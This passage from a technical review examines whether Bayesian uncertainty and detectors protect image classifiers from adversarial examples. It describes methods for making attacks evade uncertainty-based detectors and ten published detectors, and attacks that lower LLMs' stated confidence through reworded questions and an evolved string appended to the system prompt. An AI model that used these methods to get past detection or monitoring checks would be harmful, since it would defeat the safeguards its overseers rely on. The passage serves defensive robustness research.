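| Accurate Bayesian sampling | 0.976 | 0.558 |
| Accurate sampling, with a prior that favours similar weights | 1.000 | 0.341 |

Accurate sampling removed the confident mistakes but slightly lowered confidence on ordinary points. The last row shows the effect of adding a prior assumption that the 500 weights share a common mean, which is nearly the rotational symmetry that Gal and Smith ask for. This prior restored the lost confidence, and the model correctly labelled even the worst point found. This is about the best result that supporters of the confidence reading could hope for, but Bekasov and Murray had built much of the answer into the model. Squaring the inputs already restricts the border to an ellipsoid, and they chose the prior because they knew the border was a sphere.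 They also remark that detecting an adversarial point is not the same as fixing the model.

### What the invariance condition assumes

In *Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Gradient-Based Attacks*, Carbone, Laurenti and colleagues (2020) object that it is unclear how to check Gal and Smith's conditions in practice, because this would require verifying that the network is invariant under every symmetry of the data. Gal and Smith concede that these symmetries are very hard to define for real images.

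A deeper problem is that the argument assumes the model has already learned the classes correctly. The set $\mathcal{T}$ contains all transformations that preserve the label, and the model can accept every valid image only if some transformation in $\mathcal{T}$ produces that image from a training image. A model with all these invariances therefore already groups every valid panda with a training panda and every valid gibbon with a training gibbon, so the training set only has to provide the name of each group.

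The invariance condition may even rule out the attack by definition. Adding the faint gibbon pattern to photographs does not change what a person sees. If the true label probabilities do not change either, adding the pattern is one of the transformations in $\mathcal{T}$, and the model has to ignore it. The non-robust features of Ilyas and colleagues would then have no influence on its answers to perturbed images. If the label probabilities are undefined for perturbed images because such images never occur naturally, the invariance condition does not apply and the argument depends entirely on the uncertainty condition.

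The argument is not circular as a whole, because an ideal Bayesian network avoids confident mistakes even without the invariances. But that network rejects almost every input that was not in its training data, and a lookup table that answers only for its training images would be just as safe. According to the strong version of the confidence reading, a model with sound uncertainty would reject adversarial inputs and few ordinary ones. A model can do this only if it has the invariances, so the strong version depends on the flaw reading's main point, that the model must learn the right thing about the classes.

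Gal and Smith answer that good test results are evidence of the right invariances. They prove that if a model has zero expected error and the data are unambiguous, it must be invariant to every transformation in $\mathcal{T}$, except perhaps on a set of inputs with probability zero. They cite a Bayesian network with more than 99% accuracy on MNIST as evidence that real models come close.

The spheres show why "close" may not be enough. The network that made no errors on 20 million points was far from rotation-invariant, and so was the ellipsoid network with most of its $\alpha_i$ out of range. Zero error implies the invariances, but an error rate too small to measure does not, at least in many dimensions. An accuracy of 99% is good evidence that a model will accept and correctly label most ordinary images, but not that it will handle the rare inputs an attacker will look for.

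### Whether the networks disagree where they should

The uncertainty condition depends on disagreement among plausible networks. If they all make the same mistake on a perturbed image, their average makes it too, and the mutual information is close to zero. Smith and Gal point out that mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the averaged prediction, so an attacker who makes that prediction confident also makes the mutual information low. If the averaged prediction gives one of two classes a probability of 99%, the mutual information is at most 0.08 bits. Mutual information can distinguish an attacked image from an ambiguous one, but it cannot detect a mistake that the averaged network makes with high confidence.

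Carbone and colleagues give a theoretical reason to expect plausible networks to disagree away from the data. In an idealised limit with unlimited data, very large networks and no prior preference among weights, all the plausible networks agree on the data. But for any network whose loss rises in some direction away from the data, there is an equally plausible one whose loss falls by the same amount in that direction. The cat-and-dog classifiers with weights 92 and −92 are the simplest such pair. The gradients of such pairs cancel, so an attack that starts from a data point has no average gradient to follow.

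The result covers only the gradient at the data points, so it does not rule out attacks that start a small random distance away, as Mądry and colleagues' did, or attacks that need no gradient. Carbone and colleagues expect considerable protection outside the limit too, but the theorem does not prove this.

In practice, trained networks often agree on the wrong answer. Goodfellow and his co-authors attacked an ensemble of twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds, and its error rate was 91.1%, about the same as for a single network. Nguyen and colleagues averaged three networks with different architectures and still evolved images that fooled the ensemble with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues describe would explain this agreement if the networks share them.

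A defender of the confidence reading can answer that such groups are poor substitutes for proper Bayesian averaging, and on the spheres this is true. The points that fooled Bekasov and Murray's ensemble also fooled a second ensemble trained in the same way, whereas the worst points for one accurate sample of weights did not fool a fresh sample. Training several networks by the same procedure does not sample all the functions that fit the data. It is harder to say whether accurate sampling would help as much with photographs. Such sampling would have to give substantial weight to networks that ignore the faint patterns, even though those patterns help predict the training labels.

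Accurate sampling is impractical for large networks, so researchers usually use dropout instead, which switches off random units and treats each resulting network as a sample. Smith and Gal used an autoencoder to represent images as pairs of numbers, then mapped a dropout network's mutual information across those pairs. They found "holes", regions far from any digit where the network was still confident. It confidently labelled one nonsense image from these holes a 2. Averaging several dropout networks removed some of the holes, and Gal and Smith's HMC network had none.

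Smith and Gal took this as evidence that adversarial examples result from how people train neural networks and compute their predictions, and are not intrinsic to the networks. Dropout had made networks harder to fool though nobody had designed it to resist attacks, and Smith and Gal expected better approximations to do more. When Feng and colleagues later attacked such approximations, the more recent ones failed too.

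## How uncertainty estimates hold up under attack

Gal and Smith's ideal network averages over every set of weights that fits the training data. Nobody can compute that average for a deep network, so people who want Bayesian uncertainty use substitutes. Researchers have tested several of these against attacks since 2017. The early results mostly favoured the view that adversarial examples are a failure of confidence estimation, but many of the tests used attacks that were too weak or did not work.

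### Substitutes for the full average

Bayes' rule gives the plausibility of the weights $\omega$ after seeing the training data $D$, known as the posterior:

$$p(\omega \mid D) \propto p(D \mid \omega)\, p(\omega)$$

The first factor is the probability that a network with these weights gives to the training labels. The second, the prior, usually favours small weights. In practice, one draws several sets of weights from the posterior and averages their predictions. The entropy of this average, called the total uncertainty, covers both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty.

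Hamiltonian Monte Carlo comes closest to drawing from the true posterior. It treats the current weights as the position of a ball on a surface that is low where the posterior is high. It gives the ball a random push, follows its path in small steps, and accepts or rejects the end point by a rule that makes the draws match the posterior in the long run. Every step needs a pass through all the training data. Feng and colleagues put the practical limit at a few hundred thousand parameters, whereas ResNet-18, a small network by current standards, has about 11 million.

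Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution $q$, typically an independent bell curve for each weight, and adjusts $q$ by ordinary optimisation:

$$\max_q \; \mathbb{E}_{q(\omega)}\big[\log p(D \mid \omega)\big] - \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big)$$

The first term favours weights that explain the data, and the second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, penalises distance from the prior. Optimising both together is equivalent to bringing $q$ as close to the posterior as its simple form allows, but the result often understates uncertainty. Suppose that in the cat-and-dog example only weights near 92 and near −92 were plausible. One bell curve cannot cover both without also covering the implausible weights in between, so it ends up covering only one of them. The disagreement that revealed the attacked cat then disappears. A newer version, function-space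 variational inference, compares the functions that networks compute instead of their weights.

Dropout is also a form of variational inference, and the cheapest, because it needs only one trained network.

### The favourable results

Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, attacked four kinds of approximate Bayesian network on MNIST with the one-step method. The networks were still easy to fool, but three measures of their uncertainty rose with the size of the attack, much as they did under random noise. Grosse, Pfaff and colleagues (2017), in *How Wrong Am I?*, found something similar for Gaussian processes, Bayesian models that average over functions directly instead of over weights. Even untuned uncertainty thresholds rejected adversarial examples in many of their tests. Smith and Gal (2018) reported that a dropout network's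 epistemic uncertainty could help detect perturbed photographs of cats and dogs.

Carbone and colleagues made the stronger claim in 2020 that Bayesian networks still label inputs correctly under attack. Their theorem on cancelling gradients holds only in an idealised limit, so they tested finite networks on MNIST with a perturbation budget of 0.1. Under the iterated attack, a network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo labelled 97.0% of the digits correctly, and a variational one labelled 93.8% correctly.

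In the same experiment, Carbone and colleagues changed every pixel by 0.1 up or down at random, which cut the Monte Carlo network's accuracy to 85.0%. Random changes did more harm than either attack in three of their four comparisons, which also covered FashionMNIST, a collection of small greyscale pictures of clothes. They took this as a sign that the gradients had vanished. They may be right, but the result also proves that the attacks missed harmful changes within the budget.

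In a later paper, *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues describe the cancellation for whole Bayesian networks as a conjecture in their earlier paper and prove it for infinitely wide ones, which behave like Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process predicts with a weighted sum over the training images, and for many common types the weights depend on the inner product of each training image with the input. If all the training images lie in a flat subspace, a small step at right angles to it leaves every inner product unchanged, so the average prediction has no slope in that direction.

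Flatness is a strong assumption. Together, the MNIST digits span nearly all of their 784 dimensions, apart from pixels near the edge that are always black, so hardly any direction is at right angles to all of them. Bortolussi and colleagues expect the result to hold approximately for curved data too, because often only nearby training images influence a prediction. Their new experiments were less striking than those of 2020. Under the iterated attack, with the same budget of 0.1, accuracy was 86.4% for the Monte Carlo network, 50.8% for a variational network and 33.4% for an ordinary one. On unaltered digits, the Monte Carlo network was less accurate than the ordinary one, at 91.4% against 98.4%.

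### Errors in the attacks

Feng and colleagues read the code behind these claims wherever it was public and nobody had already refuted the result, and they found mistakes in every case.

One mistake concerns what the attacker should follow. The user acts on the averaged prediction, so the attack should raise the loss of the average. A formula that Rawat and colleagues had already worked out shows what this involves. If network $i$ gives the true class a probability $p_i$ and has loss $L_i$, the gradient of the loss of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ is

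$$\nabla_x L(\bar p) = \frac{\sum_i p_i \,\nabla_x L_i}{\sum_i p_i}$$

The gradient of the averaged prediction's loss gives the most weight to networks that still give the right answer. If two networks assign that answer probabilities of 0.90 and 0.01, the first gets 99% of the weight. Carbone and colleagues instead took the plain average of the networks' loss gradients. The second network then usually has more influence than the first because its loss is steeper, although it is already fooled and fooling it further helps the attack little.

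The second mistake is easy to make with standard software. Attack packages take logits as input and apply the softmax themselves, but a Bayesian network averages after the softmax and outputs probabilities. Applying the softmax again flattens these probabilities, which distorts the loss used by the attack. With ten classes, a prediction of 100% becomes one of 23%. The logits of some of these networks were also so large that numerical errors made the gradient exactly zero for many images.

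Feng and colleagues corrected the loss, divided the logits by 100 while computing the attack, and tested the resulting images on the original networks:

| Network on MNIST | One-step, reported | One-step, re-evaluated | Iterated, reported | Iterated, re-evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 96.0% | 11.62% | 97.0% | 2.19% |
| Variational | 93.6% | 51.45% | 93.8% | 0.07% |

These figures overstate the effect of the mistakes alone. The re-evaluation allowed changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, three times the limit in the original experiment, and used 40 steps instead of 15. The higher limit is the usual one for MNIST, but part of the fall from 97.0% to 2.19% must come from raising it.

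Feng and colleagues' own comparison with ordinary networks is better evidence. They trained the same small convolutional network in several ways and attacked every version in the same way. On MNIST, robust accuracy was 0.57% with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 1.10% with ordinary training. On FashionMNIST, with a budget of 0.1, it was 6.73% and 8.02%, respectively. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, three approximate methods scored between 4.2% and 5.3%, and ordinary training scored 4.7%. At smaller budgets, the results varied considerably with the random seed and training settings, but the Bayesian networks had no marked advantage there either. Feng and colleagues do not dispute the theorem itself, only that it describes networks of a size people can train.

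The experiment on cats and dogs had other problems. Smith and Gal had left the network in training mode, which rescales each batch of images by that batch's statistics. Since clean, perturbed and noisy images went through in separate batches, the rescaling could reveal which group an image belonged to. Their code also clipped the noisy images' pixel values, which ranged from 0 to 255, to between 0 and 1. This made the noisy images nearly identical to one another, and the network's predictions on them were very confident. After Feng and colleagues fixed all these problems, the detector did no better than chance, and epistemic uncertainty was no more useful than total uncertainty. A stronger attack reduced the network's accuracy to 2% and also evaded the detector.

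In a fourth paper, from 2021, the attack targeted a single randomly drawn network instead of the average. Its step size was thousands of times larger than the perturbation limit, so every step moved the image to a corner of the allowed region.

### Measuring detection

The strong confidence reading allows wrong labels as long as the network is unsure of them, so low robust accuracy alone does not refute it. Feng and colleagues therefore also measured whether uncertainty separates attacked images from clean ones. They mixed equal numbers of both and rejected the most uncertain images, raising the share rejected from 0% to 99% in steps of one percentage point. The score is the average of the accuracies on the images that remained at each step.

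Suppose half the images are attacked and the network mislabels only those, so accuracy starts at 50%. A perfect detector rejects the attacked images first, so accuracy reaches 100% when half the images are gone, while the worst possible detector rejects the clean ones first and accuracy falls to 0%. Feng and colleagues put the scores for these cases at 87.5 and 12.5, with 50 for random rejection, by assuming that accuracy changes linearly. But rejected images also drop out of the total, so after rejecting a share $r$ the perfect detector has an accuracy of $0.5/(1-r)$. By my calculation the exact limits are about 84.7 and 15.3, so a score of 17 is very close to the worst possible.

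Their strongest attack has two stages. The first 40 steps push the image towards a wrong label. The next 40 start from that result and lower the total uncertainty, while keeping the image within the perturbation budget around the original. The table compares this attack with the one-step attack.

| Method | MNIST, one-step | MNIST, two-stage | FashionMNIST, one-step | FashionMNIST, two-stage | CIFAR-10, one-step | CIFAR-10, two-stage |
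|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 86.7 | 60.2 | 76.2 | 41.3 | – | – |
| Dropout | 83.3 | 27.3 | 75.3 | 28.9 | 77.0 | 19.7 |
| Variational, over weights | 75.0 | 20.3 | 62.0 | 24.9 | 82.4 | 19.9 |
| Variational, over functions | 88.5 | 17.5 | 69.6 | 24.2 | 85.2 | 20.1 |

The one-step columns show why the first studies were so encouraging. Uncertainty does rise under that attack, as Rawat and colleagues saw. (The scores can exceed the limits above because a one-step attack leaves some labels right.) But the rise depends more on the attack than on the network. The approximate methods scored only between 20 and 39 under an iterated attack, even though it was designed only to produce a wrong label and not to lower uncertainty. Raising the loss step after step moved the images so far into the wrong class's region that the network's uncertainty was lower for them than for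 clean images.

Feng and colleagues ran a related test on images outside the classes the network was trained on. They showed digit classifiers pictures of clothes, and attacked only the clothes, to raise the classifiers' confidence in them. Without an attack, every method distinguished clothes from digits well, with scores around 84. Under attack, the approximate methods fell to between 15 and 20 and Monte Carlo to 47. For CIFAR-10 networks given attacked photographs of house numbers, the scores were between 15.2 and 15.4, the lowest possible. This result is more damaging to the confidence reading, because a network trained only on digits should be uncertain about clothes, yet a small change was enough to make its confidence higher for clothes than for real digits.

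### The Monte Carlo exception

On MNIST, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo scored 60 under an attack designed to defeat it. That is above chance, a little over a quarter of the way from random to perfect, and more than twice the score of any other method, but it is still too low to rely on. On FashionMNIST it scored 41, so a user who rejected the uncertain images would have discarded more good ones than bad.

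This gives the confidence reading some real but limited support, since the method closest to the true posterior did best, as the reading predicts. How strong that support is depends on details of the test, some of which may have helped the method and others hurt it. The network had about 100,000 parameters and was trained on 10,000 digits, a sixth of the usual training set. Plausible networks can disagree more when there is less data, which may have helped. But Feng and colleagues kept only 100 draws after discarding the first 100, and such a short run may have missed much of the posterior. The attack used just ten draws at each step because ten were enough to make the network mislabel the digits, but an attacker who used a hundred might well lower the 60 further.

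The obvious next step would be to test a larger network sampled with the same care. Feng and colleagues call the robustness of such networks an open question because sampling them requires a supercomputer.

### Attacks that aim at uncertainty

Feng and colleagues were not the first to target uncertainty. Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, had already turned against the thresholds that looked promising a year earlier. They searched for the smallest change $\delta$ to an input $x$ that meets two conditions:

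$$\min_\delta \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \text{confidence}(x+\delta) > 0.95, \quad \text{uncertainty}(x+\delta) \le \text{uncertainty}(x)$$

Confidence here means confidence in the wrong class. The second condition requires the model's uncertainty to be no higher for the altered input than for the original. Because the uncertainty of Bayesian networks fluctuates too much for a smooth search, the attack targeted Gaussian process classifiers trained to detect spam or to distinguish between two digits or two types of clothing. It succeeded every time, although confidence often stopped just short of the target, at about 0.948.

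Grosse and colleagues found that an attacker could get low uncertainty as well as high confidence with almost no extra change to the input. For telling 3s from 8s, the average change was 0.029 when the attack required only high confidence and 0.030 when it also required low uncertainty. For 1s and 9s, it was 0.053 in both cases. If uncertainty were an independent check on the label, passing it should have required a larger change. The altered inputs also fooled a Bayesian neural network that was not used to make them, and its wrong answers often came with high confidence and low uncertainty.

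Bortolussi and colleagues later proved that gradients vanish for Gaussian processes. This is compatible with the earlier result because the theorem covers only the slope at the data points, and only in directions perpendicular to the data, so an attacker can still move along the data.

One can also attack confidence and leave the label alone. Galil and El-Yaniv (2021), in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, lower the network's confidence in images that it labels correctly and raise it in images that it labels wrongly:

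1. Compute the direction in which small pixel changes raise the confidence in the current label.
2. Step against that direction if the label is right, and along it if the label is wrong.
3. If the step changes the label, halve it and try again, up to 15 times. If every attempt changes the label, leave the image as it was.

The attacker has to know the true labels or guess them well. Galil and El-Yaniv measured the damage by averaging the error rate over all confidence thresholds. For EfficientNetB0, a network that labels 77.67% of ImageNet photographs correctly, the attack raised this average from 6.9% to 55.3% without changing the network's accuracy. Nearly all of the 20% of answers it was most confident in were wrong after the attack. The changes to pixel values averaged 0.0026 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is less than one of the 255 steps in an image file, so an attacker would need to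 feed pixel values to the network directly.

Larger changes worked even when the attacker could see only the network's labels. Using other networks as stand-ins, with a budget of 0.05, Galil and El-Yaniv raised the average error of an ensemble of five networks from 6.4% to 38.1%, and that of a dropout network from 8.6% to 26.1%. Ensembles with more members held up better. These attacks would not lower robust accuracy, because they change no labels, so a network could be perfectly robust by that measure and still be useless to someone who relies on its confidence.

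*Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models* (Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua, 2025) generalises such attacks. The attacker chooses a full predictive distribution as the target and searches for the input that brings the model's own distribution closest to it, using only random draws from the model. The paper tests this on a small variational network trained on digits, whose uncertainty was normally low for digits and high for letters. Changes with a Euclidean size of 0.5 made the two nearly indistinguishable by uncertainty. Raising the network's uncertainty about a digit was easier than lowering it for a letter.

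In another test by Arce and colleagues, a dishonest winery misreports a wine's chemical measurements to a rating agency that uses a Bayesian neural network. The network has only three hidden units, and they sampled its weights carefully with a variant of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Even so, a change of size 0.7 in the measurements raised the predicted probability that the wine scored above 7.5 from almost zero to more than 0.9.

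### Language models that state their confidence

A chatbot's answer can include a confidence level, for instance "B, 80%". Users often have no other measure of confidence, since many providers do not give access to the model's internal probabilities. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, tested how well these stated confidence levels withstand small changes in wording.

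One attack involved deleting each word of a question in turn to see which ones most affected the model's stated confidence, then replacing those words with synonyms or introducing common typing errors, while keeping the meaching close to the original. A second kind of attack used an evolutionary search to find a string of words that lowers confidence on many questions when appended to the system prompt. The experiments used questions from medical and general-knowledge tests and ran on Llama-3-8B and GPT-3.5-turbo, with checks on Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o.

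The attacks lowered average confidence by up to 30%. They also changed answers, including, in the worst case, every answer that had been correct. This was a side effect, since the attacks were designed only to lower the stated confidence. Lowering an image classifier's top probability far enough must eventually change the label, but a language model states its confidence as text, so its answer doesn't have to change too. Most of the defences that Obadinma and Zhu tried did not help, and some made the problem worse.

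These results show that stated confidence is fragile, but they do little to help decide between the two readings. The attacks lowered the models' stated confidence, whereas the altered panda is a problem because it raises the network's confidence. Nobody searched for rewordings that produce a wrong answer with high stated confidence. The models are also several generations behind those of late 2026, so the size of the effect may be quite different today.

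### Whether the ideal model is untouched

A defender of the strong confidence reading can still reply that these models only approximate the ideal, since no experiment on a variational network can refute a theorem about exact averages. But that reply is convincing only if there is some reason to expect the ideal to behave differently.

Better approximation did not steadily improve detection, as it should have if poor approximation were the whole problem. Monte Carlo's lead fits that explanation, but the other methods' results do not. Function-space variational inference, which Feng and colleagues regard as the state of the art, scored lowest under the two-stage attack on both MNIST and FashionMNIST. They point out that it did better with ResNet-18, but its lead on CIFAR-10 was at most 0.4 points, about the size of the measurement error.

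Better sampling would close only part of the gap to Gal and Smith's ideal model, which has the right invariances as well as the right uncertainty. Even a perfect sample from the posterior of a small convolutional network has only the invariances that the network and its training data supply.

Exact Bayesian inference is possible in linear regression because the posterior has a simple formula. In one test by Arce and colleagues, a model learned from ten data points, and the attacker tried to quadruple the variance of a prediction. A change of size 1 was not enough, since the point lay among the training data and variance grows only with distance from them. Uncertainty of this kind behaves as the confidence-estimation explanation requires, but the predictions were still easy to move. On California house-price data, a change of size 0.2 to the description of a house cut the average gap between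 the prediction and the attacker's false target from 2.27 to 0.36. If such a change follows a direction in which houses ordinarily vary, the model's uncertainty need not increase.

This seems the most serious difficulty for the reply. The faint patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found also vary across ordinary photographs and predict their labels, so an exact posterior could be quite certain that a gibbon pattern means a gibbon.

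Some researchers train Bayesian networks on attacked images rather than wait for better sampling methods. *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* (2025) trains variational networks this way, in some versions on an equal mix of attacked and clean digits, and tests them against the two-stage attack of Feng and colleagues, among other attacks. Feng and colleagues had objected that earlier methods of this type replace the training data with attacked images, so the result no longer approximates the posterior for the original data. If a network trained this way resists attack, its resistance is not evidence for the ideal model, because the training has changed what the network learns about the classes.

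## Whether detecting a perturbed input is easier than labelling it

The view that adversarial examples are a failure of confidence estimation does not depend on Bayesian networks. Any detector would do if it flagged perturbed images but not ordinary ones, and it seems reasonable to expect that someone can build one. A reader who sees "cst" knows that it is a misprint without knowing whether the writer meant "cat", "cot" or "cut". Similarly, a network might detect that a photograph has been perturbed even if it cannot identify the panda in it.

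Many researchers turned to detection around 2016 for this reason, after most attempts to make networks label perturbed images correctly had failed.

### Ten detectors and an informed attacker

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers, all about a year old or less. The detectors relied on quite different signals. Three used a second neural network trained to tell perturbed images from ordinary ones. Three used principal component analysis, which describes images by the directions in which they vary most. Two used statistical tests to compare images with ordinary ones. Another blurred the image before classifying it, and the last measured how much a dropout network's outputs varied.

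How well a detector works depends on what the attacker knows. Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about the detector and used a strong attack on the classifier. An attacker who knew the detector and its parameters beat all ten. Against that attacker, five detectors added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple data such as MNIST.

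The informed attacker looks for a small change that satisfies the classifier and the detector together. In general form, the search is

$$\min_{x'} \; \|x'-x\|_2^2 + c\,\big(\ell_{\text{class}}(x') + \ell_{\text{detect}}(x')\big)$$

The first loss falls as the network's score for the attacker's chosen label rises relative to the other labels. The second penalises inputs that would set off the detector, and the constant $c$ balances both losses against the size of the change. The details of the losses matter because a badly scaled one gives the search no useful gradient, which makes a weak detector look strong.

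One of the second-network detectors caught 98% of perturbed MNIST digits when the attacker didn't know about it. An attacker who did know evaded it every time, and doing so raised the average Euclidean size of the change only from 2.05 to 2.31. Another used the inner-layer outputs of a CIFAR-10 classifier and caught 99% of simple attacks. The best version that Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% of strong attacks that weren't designed to evade it, while rejecting 28% of ordinary images.

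Keeping the detector secret did not help much. In one test, the attacker trained a copy of the defended network on half of the MNIST training images, while the defender used the other half. Attacks built using the copy fooled the defended network 98% of the time, with changes only 4% larger than those needed to fool an undefended network.

Two of the failures are relevant to the hypothesis that adversarial examples lie where data are rare. Perturbed MNIST digits stood out in the directions with the least variation, but only because the attack had slightly brightened pixels at the edge of the image, which are nearly always black in MNIST. On CIFAR-10 the difference disappeared. A second detector used the outputs of the network's last hidden layer to measure how close an image was to the training images of its assigned class. On CIFAR-10, it scored the perturbed image as more typical than the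 original in 80% of cases. A detector therefore cannot rely on the network's own features to make perturbed images look unusual, though this result doesn't show that such images are common in the space of all images.

Dropout was the hardest of the ten detectors to beat. It caught 95% of the CIFAR-10 attacks by an unaware attacker, and it still caught 60% of Carlini and Wagner's first informed attack on MNIST. They then drew many versions of the network with different units switched off and searched for a change that made all of them give the same wrong label, which succeeded 98% of the time. The changes had to be nearly twice as large on MNIST, where people could begin to notice them, and about five times as large on CIFAR-10, where people still could not. Dropout is also the detector closest to the confidence reading, so its relative success gives that reading some support, although Feng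 and colleagues later defeated it within the usual limits on the size of the change.

Carlini and Wagner concluded that no known intrinsic property separates adversarial examples from ordinary images. The ten detectors they tested failed, but that does not rule out the existence of such a property or a future detector that uses it.

### From a detector to a classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detecting perturbed inputs robustly is equivalent to classifying them robustly at half the perturbation size, except for the computing time involved. Suppose one CIFAR-10 classifier labels 90% of images correctly under every change of up to 4/255. Suppose another has a reject option and, for 90% of images, labels the original correctly and either labels correctly or rejects every version changed by up to 8/255. The second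 result sounds more modest, since rejecting an image is supposed to be easier than labelling it, but achieving it would be as large an advance as the first, computing time aside. In 2021 the best classifier trained without external data reached about 79% at 4/255, so a claim of 90% would have met with disbelief.

The theorem needs two measures of error. For a classifier $f$ without a reject option, the robust risk at distance $\varepsilon$ is one minus the robust accuracy:

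$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{f(\hat x) \ne y\}\Big]$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two images and $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. A detector $g$, in Tramèr's usage, is a classifier that may also output $\bot$, for "rejected". Its robust risk with detection is

$$R^{\varepsilon}_{\text{adv-det}}(g) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{d(x,\hat x)\le \varepsilon} \mathbb{1}\{g(x)\ne y \;\text{ or }\; g(\hat x)\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

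Rejecting a perturbed image does not count as an error, but rejecting an unperturbed one does. Otherwise, a detector that rejected everything would make no errors. The ordinary risk $R$ is the error rate on unperturbed images, counting rejections as errors.

The theorem states that if a detector $g$ has ordinary risk $\alpha$ and robust risk with detection $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon$, one can construct a classifier $f$ with ordinary risk at most $\alpha$ and robust risk at most $\beta$ at distance $\varepsilon/2$. The classifier handles an input $\hat x$ as follows:

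1. Run $g$ on $\hat x$. If $g$ gives a label, output it.
2. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that $g$ accepts, and output the label of that input.
3. If there is no such input, pick a label at random.

To see why this works, take an image $x$ with label $y$ on which $g$ is robust at distance $\varepsilon$, and let an attacker move it to some $\hat x$ at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If $g$ accepts $\hat x$, the label is $y$, because $\hat x$ is well within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. If $g$ rejects $\hat x$, the search cannot come back empty, because $x$ itself is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ and $g$ accepts it. The search may find a different input $x'$ first. But by the triangle inequality,

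$$d(x,x') \le d(x,\hat x) + d(\hat x,x') \le \frac{\varepsilon}{2} + \frac{\varepsilon}{2} = \varepsilon$$

so $x'$ is also within the distance at which $g$ is robust. Since $g$ accepts $x'$, it must label it $y$. The classifier is therefore right about every $\hat x$ within $\varepsilon/2$ of $x$, and it can fail only on images where the detector fails too. On unperturbed images it copies the detector's labels, and it can only gain from guessing where the detector rejects.

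The same argument is standard in the theory of error-correcting codes. Suppose a sender transmits one bit by repeating it three times, so the only valid messages are 000 and 111. If noise flips one or two bits, the receiver can detect the error because the result is not a valid message. To correct it, the receiver picks the valid message that differs in the fewest bits, which works only if at most one bit has flipped. The code can detect twice as many errors as it can correct, and both numbers depend on how far apart the valid messages are.

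A reader can tell that "cst" is a misprint but can't repair it, because "cat", "cot" and "cut" are all one letter away. Because these words are so similar, someone who wanted to deceive the reader would change "cat" to "cut", which no proofreader can detect from the word alone. Detection seems easy when errors are random because most random errors don't produce another valid word.

### The other direction and the factor of two

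Tramèr also proved the converse, that a classifier robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector for distance $\varepsilon$. The detector labels the input with the classifier, searches within $\varepsilon/2$ of it for a point that gets a different label, and rejects the input if it finds one. If the detector accepted a wrong label for some $\hat x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ from $x$, the classifier would give that wrong label to every point within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$, including the point halfway to $x$. This contradicts the classifier's robustness at $\varepsilon/2$ around $x$, which guarantees that it labels the halfway point correctly.

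In this direction, the detector rejects every unperturbed image on which the classifier is not robust, so its ordinary accuracy is no better than the classifier's robust accuracy. The first direction works for any metric, but this one requires an image halfway between the original and the perturbed image. The usual distances between images guarantee that one exists, but some metrics do not. For example, if the distance is the number of altered pixel values and the attacker alters three, no image is within one and a half of both.

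Because of the factor of two, a reject option does help. The classifier that reached 79% at 4/255 implies a detector that handles 79% of the images at 8/255, whereas similar classifiers from the same group, without a reject option, reached only about 65% at 8/255. This gain of about 14 percentage points is far smaller than one would hope for if adversarial examples were a failure of confidence estimation. Achieving it also requires a search that nobody can carry out exactly on a deep network.

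Limits on what any classifier can achieve carry over to detectors as well. For some artificial tasks, theorists have proved that high ordinary accuracy rules out high robust accuracy at a distance $\varepsilon$. By Tramèr's theorem, the same trade-off then holds for detectors at $2\varepsilon$. (The paper gives $\varepsilon/2$ at this point, which appears to be a slip.)

### What published detectors implied

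Tramèr used the theorem to check 14 published detectors. Many papers report only how often a detector misses attacks and how often it rejects ordinary images, so he added these two rates to the classifier's ordinary error to get an upper bound on the robust risk with detection. The sum can count the same image twice, so it tends to understate the robustness that the papers claim.

Miller and colleagues had published a CIFAR-10 detector in 2019 whose figures amount to at least 75% robust accuracy with detection, for changes of Euclidean size up to 2.9. By the theorem, anyone with enough computing time could turn it into a classifier with 75% robust accuracy for changes up to 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. Either Miller and colleagues had more than doubled the record for robust classification, or stronger attacks would break their detector.

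For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier much better than the best known, though none of the papers claimed such a breakthrough. Most had tested only a fixed set of attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Some had tried adaptive attacks, but probably weak ones. One MNIST detector supposedly withstood adaptive changes of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class. An attacker allowed changes that large can often replace the image with a real picture of a different digit, which no detector could distinguish from an unperturbed input.

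The check can expose an implausible claim, but passing it is not evidence that a detector works, because even a detector for which only modest claims are made may fail completely against a better attack.

Certified defences come with a mathematical guarantee, so their figures cannot be inflated by weak attacks. They match the theorem closely:

| Distance for the detector | Certified accuracy with detection | Certified accuracy of a classifier at half the distance |
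|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 37% | 39% |
| 16/255 | 32% | 33% |

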